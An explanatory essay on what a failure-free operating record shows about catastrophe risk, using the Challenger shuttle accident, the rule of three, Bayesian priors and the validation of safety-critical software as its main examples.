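# What a safe operating record shows, and does not show, about the risk of catastrophe

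## What is the mistake in trusting a safe operating record?

Years of operation without a disaster are some evidence that a system is safe, because dangerous systems tend to fail sooner than safe ones. The mistake is to treat that record as proof that a disaster is very unlikely, as people often do. This reasoning went badly wrong with the space shuttle, NASA's reusable crewed spacecraft. By January 1986, NASA had flown 24 successful shuttle missions. On 28 January, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into the 25th, and all seven astronauts died. Hot gas had burned through the O-rings sealing a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets.

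The physicist Richard Feynman examined estimates of the shuttle's risk within NASA in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the Challenger accident. The estimated chance of losing the vehicle and crew ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000 per flight, with working engineers giving the higher figures and managers the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

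The estimates did not divide quite so neatly between engineers and management. For the main engines alone, Feynman collected estimates of 1 in 10,000 from engineers at the manufacturer, 1 in 300 from NASA engineers at Marshall, 1 or 2 in 100 from an independent consultant, and 1 in 100,000 from management. The Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* reports that a later director of shuttle operations remembered NASA's estimate before Challenger as 1 in 10,000. Even that is a hundredth of the engineers' usual figure.

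Managers based the figure of 1 in 100,000 on engineering judgment rather than a count of flights. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traced the number through a series of safety studies for the launch of a plutonium-powered probe. The contractor on the earliest study noted that other solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically at rates between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 launches. The committee overseeing the contract considered those data out of date and assumed 1 in 1,000 per booster, with 1 in 10,000 as a second figure. A second contractor went back to the data and got about 1 in 100. NASA's own 1985 analysis then assigned a probability of 1 in 100,000 to a fracture of the booster's case or joints, which is close to what destroyed Challenger. NASA's chief engineer, Milton Silveira, told a congressional committee that such figures came from "engineering judgment in review of the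 design", because the agency felt it lacked a statistical database.

On several earlier flights, hot gas had eaten into the seals (erosion) or leaked past them (blow-by), but the shuttle had returned safely. At the reviews where officials cleared each launch, they took those flights as evidence that the next one would be safe. Feynman compared this to Russian roulette, where it is little comfort for the next shot that the first one "got off safely". The design allowed for no erosion at all, he objected, so each damaged seal was a sign that the joint was behaving in a way nobody understood. The damage varied from flight to flight and from joint to joint, and a joint that deviates a little for unknown reasons may deviate more next time.

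Feynman criticized one argument from the reviews in particular. Erosion on an earlier flight had gone a third of the way through the radius of a ring, and in an experiment a ring had failed only when someone cut it a full radius deep. Officials concluded that they had a safety factor of three, a term engineers use for a structure that could carry three times its expected load undamaged. Feynman answered that if a new bridge takes its expected load and a beam cracks a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor and its design has failed. The mathematical model of erosion did not help much either, because it was a curve fitted to scattered data, and erosion of twice the predicted depth was quite plausible.

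The sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the launch decision at length, rejects the comparison to roulette. In a passage that Aerossurance's *NASA Challenger Launch Decision* quotes, she argues that engineering analysis of the damage and the success of later missions persuaded both engineers and managers that flying was safe. Feynman left open whether managers had inflated the shuttle's reliability to protect its funding or sincerely believed the number. If Vaughan is right, people can make this mistake even when they are careful and acting in good faith.

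### What 24 safe flights were worth

An *operating record* is the history of a system's use, including failures and other events. *Exposure* is the amount of use in which a failure could have occurred, counted in flights, hours, miles, patients or requests. A *zero-event record* is an operating record that contains no instance of a particular failure, so a system can have a zero-event record for one kind of failure but not another. Before the Challenger accident, for example, the shuttle had a zero-event record for the loss of a crew but not for damaged seals.

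A *catastrophe* is a failure so destructive that even one is unacceptable. NASA's designers had a similar class, Criticality 1, for failures that threatened to kill the crew or destroy the vehicle. *Perceived risk* is how dangerous people feel or judge a situation to be, which can quickly diverge from the probability the data support. NASA declared the shuttle "fully operational" after only four launches, and flights soon became too routine to be news, as the Los Angeles Times' *Going Back to Space Is Still a Roll of the Dice* recalled in 1988.

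A safe record is evidence of safety. How much evidence depends on what it has to decide between. Suppose every flight carries the same risk *p* of a catastrophe, and one flight's outcome has no bearing on another's. The chance of *n* flights in a row without a loss is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 24 flights this gives:

| Risk per flight | Chance of 24 flights without a loss |
|---|---|
| 1 in 4 | 0.1% |
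| 1 in 10 | 8% |
| 1 in 25 | 38% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% |

The 24 flights were strong evidence against a risk of 1 in 4 and fair evidence against 1 in 10. They were almost no help in choosing between the engineers' estimate and the managers', because 24 flights without a disaster were only about 1.3 times as likely on the managers' figure as on the engineers'.

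The true risk may have been higher than either camp supposed. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) uses three decades of flight experience and NASA's latest risk model to estimate the risk at earlier points in the programme. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) gives Hamlin's results as 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 soon after. These are model estimates by people who already knew how both of the shuttle's fatal accidents had happened, and they may be too high. If they are about right, the first 24 crews were lucky to return safely.

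People go wrong when they infer too much from a safe record or apply it to circumstances it does not cover. Ignoring the record is also a mistake, and Feynman accused NASA of that too. He argued that if the risk really were 1 in 100,000, test flights would produce a string of perfect missions and no precise estimate of the risk. If it were much higher, troubles and near failures would appear within a reasonable number of flights, and ordinary statistics could be used to estimate the risk from them. The shuttle's flights had produced such troubles.

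Feynman's own estimate for the main engines, for example, was based on their failures. In about 250,000 seconds of running, the engines had failed seriously perhaps 16 times, 13 of them in the first half and three in the second. He thought it reasonable to guess at one more unexpected failure in the next 250,000 seconds. An engine runs for about 500 seconds on a mission, so the chance of failure is about 1 in 500 per engine per mission, before adding anything for known problems that engineers had not yet solved. The figure is rough, and he offered it as a guess.

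### Four ways the inference fails

The simplest mistake is trusting a record that is too short. By the rule of three, a standard approximation, 24 flights without a loss rule out (at 95% confidence) only risks above about 1 in 8. NASA knew it was impractical to fly enough tests to verify very small probabilities, and IEEE Spectrum quotes a 1985 NASA analysis that gave this as a reason not to use probability figures in the shuttle's design at all. The number of flights can also overstate how much evidence there is. By 1989 the shuttle had flown 28 times, but James Ehl, a NASA safety official, warned that this did not mean 28 times as much data. NASA certified the shuttle's components and then stopped taking measurements, so in his view it had perhaps three or four real tests, all from the first development flights.

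A record may also be long enough but come from the wrong conditions. Will Willoughby, who ran reliability and safety for the Apollo moon programme, distrusted statistical testing because a test covers only particular conditions and can give people a false sense of security. The shuttle's main engines had flown mostly at 104% of their rated power, and NASA planned to run them at 109% for heavier payloads. Material data suggested that turbine blades would crack in about half the time at the higher setting, so the flights at 104% were weak support for flights at 109%. Challenger launched in record cold, although the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the booster's manufacturer had at first advised against launching below 53 degrees Fahrenheit. People can also rely too much on one programme's record when judging the next. Jones (2019), in *Space Program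 Advocacy Can Distort Project Management and Damage Systems Engineering*, thinks that success with Apollo left NASA overconfident about later programmes.

A safe operating record sometimes leaves out failures that happened. US aviation regulators counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but some at NASA proposed counting only a blade that had broken right through. Under that definition, Feynman noted, "no engine has yet failed." Gaps between inspections can also hide when a failure began. NASA limited the blades to 1,375 seconds of full-power running because inspectors had found no cracks earlier than that. But they had found a crack at 1,375 seconds, and their last inspection without cracks was at 1,100, so the crack could have started at any point between. Later experiments produced cracks at 1,150 seconds. Feynman also worried about certifying engines by the "fleet leaders", the sample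 engines that had run longest, because two engines that last are little reassurance if several others failed early and are ignored.

Finally, the risk changes over time because success leads people to change the system. Starbuck and Milliken (1988), in *Challenger*, argue that past successes raise decision-makers' confidence in future success. Engineers and managers then keep adjusting the system in ways that lower its chance of success until something serious breaks, a process they call fine-tuning. Feynman saw the same pattern in NASA's certification rules, which gradually became less strict as officials argued that a risk they had flown before was safe to fly again. He contrasted this with the shuttle's flight software, where an independent group tested every change as if it were a hostile customer and had found unexpected errors only about six times. But some managers had begun to suggest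 cutting those tests as unnecessary so late in the programme, based on a good record that was partly a result of the tests.

More flights of the same kind would solve only the problem of too little exposure. They provide no evidence about conditions the system never meets or failures nobody records, and if people reduce safety margins over time, the risk may rise as the record grows.

### Why catastrophes suffer most

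People can make the same mistake about small failures, but anyone who thinks a photocopier never jams will soon learn otherwise if it jams once a month. With catastrophes the correction comes late or never, because they are rare and even one is too many. March, Sproull and Tamuz begin *Learning from samples of one or fewer* by observing that organisations learn from experience, but that history is sometimes "not generous with experience".

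Rockets are a useful comparison because they have failed often enough to provide good statistics. Between 1957 and 1999, 390 of the world's 4,378 launch attempts failed. In a longer version of their paper, Benjamin and colleagues found that, across 19 launch systems, about 28% of the first few launches failed, compared with a long-run average of about 7%. Engineers generally fixed each cause after a failure exposed it, and the risk typically halved after about 40 flights. Nobody would choose this way of making a crewed vehicle safe. According to Hamlin, the shuttle's risk did not improve appreciably over its first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main sources. The risk fell in steps, and the large steps came after significant events such as the losses of Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia.

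Analysis can replace some of the missing experience, but not all of it. Benjamin and colleagues estimate that just before Challenger's last flight, the actual risk was about five times what a detailed study would have calculated at the time. Engineers already knew that cold could make the seals fail, but they underestimated how much it mattered. The paper attributes this largely to "overconfidence resulting from prior successes", along with weak validation of the models. More generally, *Cognitive Reactions to Rare Events* describes how uncertainty about rare events pushes people towards wishful thinking and their prior beliefs, and how people who think they have nothing to learn are unlikely to learn. Airlines now face a milder form of this problem. The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) points out that if the industry learns mainly from accidents, it has less to learn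 from as it gets better at preventing them.

Even the catastrophe is weak evidence about the rate. One loss in 25 flights is compatible, at 95% confidence, with any risk from about 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 5. It is hardly compatible with 1 in 100,000, since at that rate the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 flights is about 1 in 4,000. Five weeks after the accident, Silveira told the congressional committee that 1 in 1,000 was "probably a little pessimistic" and that he still put the risk at 1 in 100,000.

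## How low a risk can a run without failures establish?

NASA would have needed about 300,000 consecutive flights without a loss to support Silveira's figure of 1 in 100,000 from its flight record alone. The short calculation behind that number also works for launches, operations or hours of running.

As with the 24 flights, the chance of *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which shrinks as the risk *p* grows. At some value of *p* it falls to 5%, and by convention statisticians treat higher risks as ruled out. To find that value, set the chance equal to 0.05 and solve:

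(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

This is the exact 95% *upper confidence bound*, the highest failure probability that the data do not rule out at 95% confidence. Taking natural logarithms of the first line gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very nearly −*p*, so the 95% upper confidence bound after *n* independent trials without a failure is about 3/*n*. This approximation is called the *rule of three*.

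| Trials without a failure | Exact bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25.9% | 30% |
| 24 | 11.7% | 12.5% |
| 100 | 2.95% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |

The shortcut is always slightly too high, but from about 30 trials onwards the difference rarely matters. The 3 is specific to 95% confidence. Other levels have their own multipliers, equal to −ln(1 − confidence):

| Confidence | Multiplier | Exact bound after 24 trials |
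|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.7 | 2.8% |
| 90% | 2.3 | 9.1% |
| 95% | 3.0 | 11.7% |
| 99% | 4.6 | 17.5% |

The rule became well known in medicine through a 1983 article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?". The article's examples included a surgeon with a perfect record so far, a vaccine trial that found no major side effects and an airline that had never had a fatality. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, also credit a 1981 note by Louis for the rule.

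When keyhole surgery became common, some surgeons reported series of operations with no deaths or even no complications. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) applied the rule to well-known published series of keyhole appendix and gallbladder removals. No patient in these series had lost a limb or died because of an injury to a major blood vessel, but the upper bounds on that risk ran from 4 in 1,000, for a series of about 750 patients, to 12 in 100, for a series of about 25. One report had called keyhole surgery "the method of choice" for removing an appendix. Eypasch and colleagues thought such statements premature or even irresponsible when they relied on a single study. They also warned against using the bounds to rank the series. A small series has a high bound because it contains little information, and its patients may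 have been in no more danger than those in a larger series.

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* describes a hypothetical hospital that is short of beds with heart monitors and moves low-risk patients to ordinary wards. After six months, none of the 100 patients moved has had a cardiac arrest. By the rule of three, the hospital still cannot exclude a risk as high as 3 in 100, far more than it would knowingly accept for unmonitored patients.

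### The shuttle's record against the bound

By the exact bound, the shuttle's 24 flights were consistent with any risk of loss up to 1 in 8.5 per flight. Supporting the engineers' usual figure of 1 in 100 would have taken about 300 flights without a loss, more than twice the 135 that the shuttle ever made. Supporting a figure of 1 in 100,000 would have taken about 300,000 flights, or 60,000 years at the pace of the first 24, which was roughly five a year.

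NASA later estimated the risk of each shuttle flight, and its estimates for the early flights were close to the bound. The newspaper Florida Today reported in 2011 that the risk was 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, the last of which ended in the loss of Challenger, according to Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*. Hamlin's published study gives a slightly lower risk for the first flight and a risk of 1 in 90 near the end of the programme, according to Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*. On the newspaper's figures, the chance of flying the first 24 missions without a loss was about 7%. But people study the shuttle because it failed, so this example does not show that the true risk is usually this close to the bound.

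The shuttle programme manager, John Shannon, told Florida Today that "there was no way to know at the time" what the real risk was. Nobody could have known the figure, but anyone could have worked out that 24 flights did not exclude a risk of 1 in 9. Benjamin and colleagues list two outside studies among the early predictions. One, in 1982, used engineering judgment and put the risk at between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The other, a year later, drew more on data and put it at about 1 in 35. The flights could not settle this disagreement either, because both estimates are below the bound.

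After Challenger, the shuttle flew 87 missions without losing a crew, until Columbia broke up in 2003. Even that run would have supported only the claim that the risk was below about 1 in 30 per flight. An unpublished NASA analysis from 1998 put the risk at 1 in 234, which would have taken about 700 flights without a loss to support.

Nuclear power has had far more exposure than the shuttle, but its risk targets are also lower. The Reactor Safety Study, the first detailed risk assessment of its kind, predicted one core melt per 20,000 years of reactor operation. Under the rule of three, it would take 60,000 reactor-years without a core melt to support that rate. Benjamin and colleagues counted about 15,000 reactor-years worldwide, with three core melts: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima.

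### One failure in a billion hours

Designers of life-critical software have often aimed for much smaller risks. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour) takes about 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

Butler and Finelli, working at NASA's Langley Research Center, set out this problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means its average time to failure is 10 billion hours. Testing one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take 114 years, and engineers could rarely afford to test more than ten. Stopping at the first failure also gives a very imprecise estimate, so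 a more precise one would take even longer.

Butler and Finelli then considered whether engineers could get the answer faster. One way is to find and fix bugs, measure how the failure rate falls and project the trend forward. In one program from an earlier experiment, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. Assuming that this trend would continue, they calculated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the target, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

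Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and have the system follow the majority. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together only about three times in a trillion, so a manageable amount of testing could establish a tiny risk. But when the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. In more reliable software, even longer tests might not reveal this problem. If two versions failed together once in 10 million hours, a thousand times the rate expected from independent failures, a century of testing would probably not include a single joint failure.

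Testing can take far less time for programs that receive inputs rarely. If a program receives one input a day in service and engineers can test an input in a tenth of a second, the million years shrink to about 16 months. Flight-control software receives around ten inputs a second, so testing at that speed would save no time.

The argument covers only what people can learn by running the software and counting failures. The software may still be safe, and mathematical proof or careful design might give people good reason to trust it. Butler and Finelli concluded that engineers must either accept a less demanding target or stop expecting experiments to confirm the current one, and they disliked both options.

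Ordinary use accumulates operating hours faster than testing does. A fleet of 10,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would reach 3 billion hours in a century. But that evidence would be available only long after the decision to carry passengers. Developers of autonomous vehicles face a similar problem with test miles.

### What 95% confidence means

Hanley and Lippman-Hand wrote that after *n* patients without the event, "we can be 95% confident" that its chance is at most 3 in *n*. Their calculation assumes a level of risk and works out how often a run without failures would then occur. If the risk were exactly at the bound, such a run would occur one time in 20, and if the risk were higher, it would occur less often. This does not establish a 95% probability that the true risk is below the bound. Calculating a probability for the risk itself also requires a prior, which is a judgment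 of how likely each level of risk was before the record came in.

The 95% in a 95% upper bound describes how often the method gives a high enough bound over many records, and the method can do much worse among perfect records alone. Imagine 1,000 new rocket designs, each with a 20% chance of failure per launch. About five of them would get through 24 launches without a failure, and each of those five would have an upper bound of 11.7%, which is too low. The same method applied to all 1,000 designs, including those that had failures, would give a high enough bound about 97% of the time.

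The calculation also depends on three assumptions:

- **The trials are independent.** If 100 operations come in batches of ten that always succeed or fail together, they are worth only ten trials, and the bound is 26% instead of 3%.
- **The probability is constant.** If the risk varies from trial to trial, the bound still holds for its average over the record. It does not hold for the next trial if something has changed. Late in the run of 87 shuttle flights, NASA stopped using Freon to apply the foam on the external tank, in order to comply with a workplace-safety directive. More debris began to hit the orbiter, and Benjamin and colleagues put the resulting rise in risk at about 80%.
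- **Someone records every failure.** If observers miss half the failures at random, the bound doubles to about 6/*n*.

A longer record does not by itself correct for broken assumptions. If ten thousand trials break them, the calculated upper bound on the risk can be very low and still be weak evidence that the risk is low.

### Is the bound too pessimistic?

The rule of three can give upper bounds that seem absurd. Winkler and colleagues discuss an example from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, in which a dye that radiologists have long used causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new dye on 167 patients, and none has the reaction. The rule gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new dye, twelve times the known risk of the old one, though nobody has any reason to think the new dye is twelve times as dangerous.

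The bound marks where the data begin to rule risks out. It is not an estimate of the risk, so this objection fails. Any risk below the bound is still possible, including one far lower than the old dye's. People could still claim that the shuttle's risk was well below 1 in 8.5, but they needed evidence other than the count of safe flights.

The opposite mistake is to use the figure that best fits the record, which is always zero for a run without failures. Neither zero nor 1.8% helps a doctor much in choosing between the two dyes.

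Winkler and colleagues object more strongly to using the bound in further calculations because it seems cautious. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, tested positive for a rare metabolic disorder in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 babies had correctly tested negative. To work out how likely she was to have the disorder, her father and his colleagues needed the test's false-positive rate, but the programme had recorded no false positives. A rate of zero would mean that Casey certainly had the disorder. Using the rule of three's upper bound, 3 in 13,000, would put her chance of having it below 2%, because a high false-positive rate makes a false alarm the more likely explanation.

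The rule of three gave a cautious figure for the test, but using it risked understating the child's chance of having the disorder. Winkler and colleagues argued for using everything known about the false-positive rate and considering the full range of values it could take. They combined the 13,000 negative results with what medical experts already knew about the test, and estimated the rate at 1 in 14,000. That made the chance of the disorder a little over 5%, about three times what the rule of three implied.

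## How should a safe record be combined with what was known before?

People who judge a system by its record usually know other things about it too, such as how engineers designed it and how similar systems have performed. Bayes' rule is the standard way to combine that knowledge with the record. It multiplies the prior probability of each possible explanation by the chance of the record if that explanation were true, then rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. The rescaled values are the *posterior* probabilities, which take the record into account.

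Suppose the shuttle's design was either sound, with a risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, or flawed, with a risk of 1 in 100, and that the two were equally likely before the first launch. At these risks, the chances of 24 flights without a loss are 99.98% and 78.6%, so after 24 safe flights the probability that the design was flawed is

(0.5 × 0.786) ÷ (0.5 × 0.786 + 0.5 × 0.9998) ≈ 44%

So the flights lower the probability of a flaw by only six percentage points. The table shows how the answer depends on the starting belief:

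| Safe flights | Chance of a flaw, starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 8% | 44% | 88% |
| 100 | 4% | 27% | 77% |
| 300 | 0.5% | 4.7% | 31% |

People who disagreed before the first flight would still have disagreed after the 24th, because 24 safe flights were likely whether or not the design was flawed. If the flawed design's risk were 1 in 1,000 per flight, the safe record would lower the probability of a flaw only from 50% to 49.4%. A loss is far more informative, because it is a thousand times as likely with a risk of 1 in 100 as with 1 in 100,000. With those risks, losing the 25th flight would raise the probability of a flaw from 44% to 99.9%.

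The risk on the next flight is the average of the two designs' risks, weighted by the probability of each. If the two designs start at even odds, the risk is about 1 in 230 after 24 safe flights and 1 in 2,100 after 300. After 300 safe flights the design is probably sound, but the risk is still nearly 50 times the sound design's, and almost all of it comes from the 4.7% chance that the design is unsound.

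### Starting from ignorance

Real systems can have any level of risk, so a full calculation needs a prior that covers every value from 0 to 1. One way to express ignorance is to treat all these values as equally likely, which is called a uniform prior. After *n* trials without a failure, a risk of *p* then gets a weight of (1 − *p*)ⁿ, the chance that a system with that risk would have produced the record. Averaging *p* with these weights gives Laplace's *rule of succession*, which puts the probability that the next trial will fail at 1/(*n* + 2).

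Another common choice, the Jeffreys prior, gives more weight to risks near 0 and near 1. After *n* trials without a failure, it gives an estimate of 0.5/(*n* + 1). For the shuttle after 24 flights, Laplace's rule gives 3.8% and the Jeffreys prior gives 2.0%. The first estimate is almost twice the second, although both priors are meant to be neutral.

The choice between such priors often makes little difference when the data include many failures, but Winkler and colleagues point out that it matters a great deal when there are none. Moving still more of the prior's weight towards 0 and 1 can then bring the estimate as close to zero as anyone likes. They also object that these priors are unrealistic, because both put a 50% probability on a risk above one half, which nobody would believe of a new drug or a crewed spacecraft.

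*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* avoids choosing a prior and recommends an estimate of 2/(5*n*) after *n* trials without an event. This approximates the value that minimises the largest expected error. For 24 flights, it gives 1.7%. In one of the paper's examples, about 1 in 100 sepsis deaths nationally are preventable. A hospital changes how it manages sepsis patients and then sees no preventable deaths among 50. The formula gives a new risk of 0.8%, which the paper takes as a sign that the change reduced the risk.

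That conclusion is too strong. Even if the change had left the risk at 1%, the hospital would have had a 61% chance of seeing no preventable deaths among 50 patients. When a clean run is just long enough for the formula to give a figure below the old risk, an unchanged risk would still produce such a run about two times in three. The formula may be useful when someone needs a single number, but it cannot show that a new procedure is safer.

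### Starting from what people know

Winkler and colleagues prefer an *informative* prior, one that reflects what people already know. For the new dye that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients, they built a prior from two judgments: that its expected risk was 0.15%, the same as the old dye's, and that its true risk had a 95% chance of being below 0.75%. They fitted a standard curve to these judgments, and the resulting prior carried about as much information as data from 28 patients. After adding the 167 new patients, they put the expected risk at 0.022%, with a 95% chance that the true risk was below 0.11%. The rule of three puts that 95% limit at 1.8%.

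The expected risk fell by a factor of seven, which is a large drop for a record of only 167 patients. If the new dye were exactly as dangerous as the old one, there would still be a 78% chance that none of them had a reaction. The drop comes mostly from the shape of the fitted curve, which puts more than half of its probability on risks below 1 in 100 million. Doctors who had made only the two judgments might not realize that the curve attributes this belief to them. With a prior equivalent to data on 5,000 patients and the same expected risk, the 167 patients would lower the estimate only to 0.145%.

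Winkler and colleagues tested priors of different strengths. The 95% limit varied considerably but never rose above 0.4%, so any of these priors is more informative than the rule of three. But when there are no failures to correct the prior, a detail of it that nobody thought about can change the answer severalfold.

### What failure-free running can support

Software engineers face this difficulty in an extreme form. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what someone could conclude from testing a program for 1,000 hours without a failure. They assumed that the program fails at a constant rate, and they began with a prior that treats every rate as equally likely. After *t*₀ hours without a failure, the chance of running for at least another *t* hours is then

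*t*₀ ÷ (*t*₀ + *t*)

When *t* equals *t*₀, this is one half, so with no other evidence, a program that has not yet failed has an even chance of running for as long again. After 1,000 hours without failure, it has a 10% chance of running for another 9,000 hours and a 0.1% chance of running for another million. A program would need a billion hours of testing without failure to have an even chance of lasting another billion hours, roughly the level that aviation required.

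Littlewood and Strigini admitted that this prior was unrealistic, so they also worked backwards from the desired conclusion. Suppose that engineers want a 50% chance of a million hours without a failure but can test for only 1,000 hours. Under one of the priors that would justify this conclusion, they must believe before any testing that the program has a 46% chance of lasting a million hours, so a test without failures raises that chance by only four percentage points.

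Very reliable products do exist. American telephone switches reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year for some time, and people knew this from operating many copies. Littlewood and Strigini's question was whether anyone could know it beforehand, so they looked for other evidence that might justify a strong prior:

- **A good history of similar products.** If a company's last ten products all met the requirement, the rule of succession gives the eleventh a chance of 11 in 12. Even that is probably optimistic, because the new product may differ from the earlier ones in some important way.
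- **Mathematical proof.** A proof covers a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the description may be wrong. If the proof itself contains an error, it reveals nothing about how often the program fails.
- **Gradual improvement.** Testing tends to find the faults that cause frequent failures first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, and a repair can introduce a new fault.

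Combining this evidence with a clean test helps, but not enough. In the shuttle example, suppose a company's ten earlier successes lowered the initial chance of a flawed design from 50% to about 8.3%. After 24 safe flights, that chance would fall to 6.7%, and the risk on the next flight would be about 1 in 1,500. This is much lower than 1 in 230 but still far above 1 in 100,000. Littlewood and Strigini thought it wiser to design systems that rely less on their software. British nuclear guidance at the time took this approach, and never assumed that safety-critical software would fail less than once in every 10,000 times it had to act.

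Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, found the basic message still valid almost 20 years later. Some requirements had become stricter. The protection system for Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, had needed a failure probability of no more than 1 in 10 million per demand, and a proposed new reactor's needed 1 in a billion. Faster computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the doubt shifted to whether the simulation was realistic and whether the checking software would notice a failure.

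They also said they had never proposed a fixed limit of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000 on what anyone could demonstrate, though other writers had often credited them with one. The limit depends on the system and the available evidence. If they were writing the paper again, they would put more emphasis on how confident people can be in a claim, and on the probability that software contains no faults. Good development practice and proof are mainly evidence that software has no faults, and do not show that faulty software fails at some particular low rate.

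### Using only the beliefs people can justify

The prior often determines the answer, yet few people can honestly give a probability for every possible level of risk. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues introduced *conservative Bayesian inference* for this situation in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (2011). The method requires only a few justified prior beliefs and gives the most pessimistic conclusion consistent with them and the data.

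An example from Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, shows the steps:

1. Choose a claim. Here, it is that a safety system fails on no more than 1 in 10,000 demands.
2. State only what the evidence supports. The assessor is 75% confident, before testing, that the developers achieved a stricter goal of 1 in 100,000.
3. Consider every prior that fits this belief. There are infinitely many, because the assessor has not said how the 75% is spread over risks below the goal or how the other 25% is spread above it.
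4. Find the prior that gives the least confidence in the claim after *n* tests without a failure. It puts the 75% at exactly 1 in 100,000, where good software is least likely to pass every test. It puts the 25% just above 1 in 10,000, where unacceptable software is most likely to pass.
5. Apply Bayes' rule to that prior and report the result.

The worst case has the same form as the example of the sound and flawed designs. Confidence in the claim is

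0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ ÷ [0.75 × (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ + 0.25 × (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ]

This confidence rises from 75% before testing to 88% after 10,000 clean tests and 99.6% after 50,000. If the 75% belief is justified and the tests are independent, every other prior consistent with that belief gives at least as much confidence, so nobody has to believe that the software's risk has only two possible values.

The method also works when an assessor cannot say how high the risk might be. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a system has no fault that could cause a certain accident, but has no idea how high the risk is if it does have one. In the worst case, the chance of an accident on the first mission is 10%. After 24 safe missions, the worst-case chance of an accident on the next mission is about 1 in 620, and after 300 it is about 1 in 7,600. Strigini (2023) explains that safe operation gradually shows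 that the risk cannot be very high even if the system has the fault. Some doubt of this kind is reasonable even after a thorough assessment. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) gives the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of how badly wrong assessments made before operation can be.

*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) shows how much longer a safe record must be when the assessor assumes less beforehand. With a uniform prior, 4,602 clean demands (demands handled without failure) are enough to give 99% confidence that the software will also handle the next 46. In the conservative version, the assessor keeps only that prior's probabilities that the risk is below 1 in a million, between 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, or higher. Reaching the same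 conclusion then takes 46,861 clean demands.

They also stress that a prior is conservative only for a particular claim and a particular record. For a claim that the risk is below 1 in 10,000, the worst possibility is a risk just above that limit. For the chance of an accident on the next mission, the worst possibility changes as the record grows, because a high risk would probably have caused an accident already and a very low one adds little to that chance.

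### When more clean tests lower confidence

All these calculations assume the tests are independent. Salako and Zhao dropped this assumption and found that, beyond a certain point, further failure-free tests can make an assessor less confident that a system is safe.

The model's two unknowns are the overall probability of failure and the probability that one failure is followed immediately by another. If the second is higher than the first, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. In the extreme case, every test has the same outcome. A system that fails on 1 in 10,000 demands then has a 99.99% chance of passing every test, however many are run. Something like this could happen if the tests were all unusually easy, or if the checking software missed every failure.

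Suppose the assessor in the earlier example gives a 5% probability to tests whose outcomes tend to repeat in this way. Salako and Zhao's formula then gives these worst-case figures for confidence that the risk is no more than 1 in 10,000:

| Tests without a failure | Confidence if tests are independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 75% |
| 10,000 | 88% | 85% |
| 35,000 | 98.6% | 90% |
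| 100,000 | over 99.99% | 85% |
| 300,000 | over 99.99% | 43% |
| 1,000,000 | over 99.99% | 0.07% |

At first, confidence in the software rises because clean tests mainly count against software that fails often. As the record grows, even good software becomes an unlikely explanation for it. Good software with a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each test would have only a 0.005% chance of passing a million tests, while worthless tests would almost certainly produce a perfect record. By Bayes' rule, nearly all of the probability therefore shifts to the tests being worthless.

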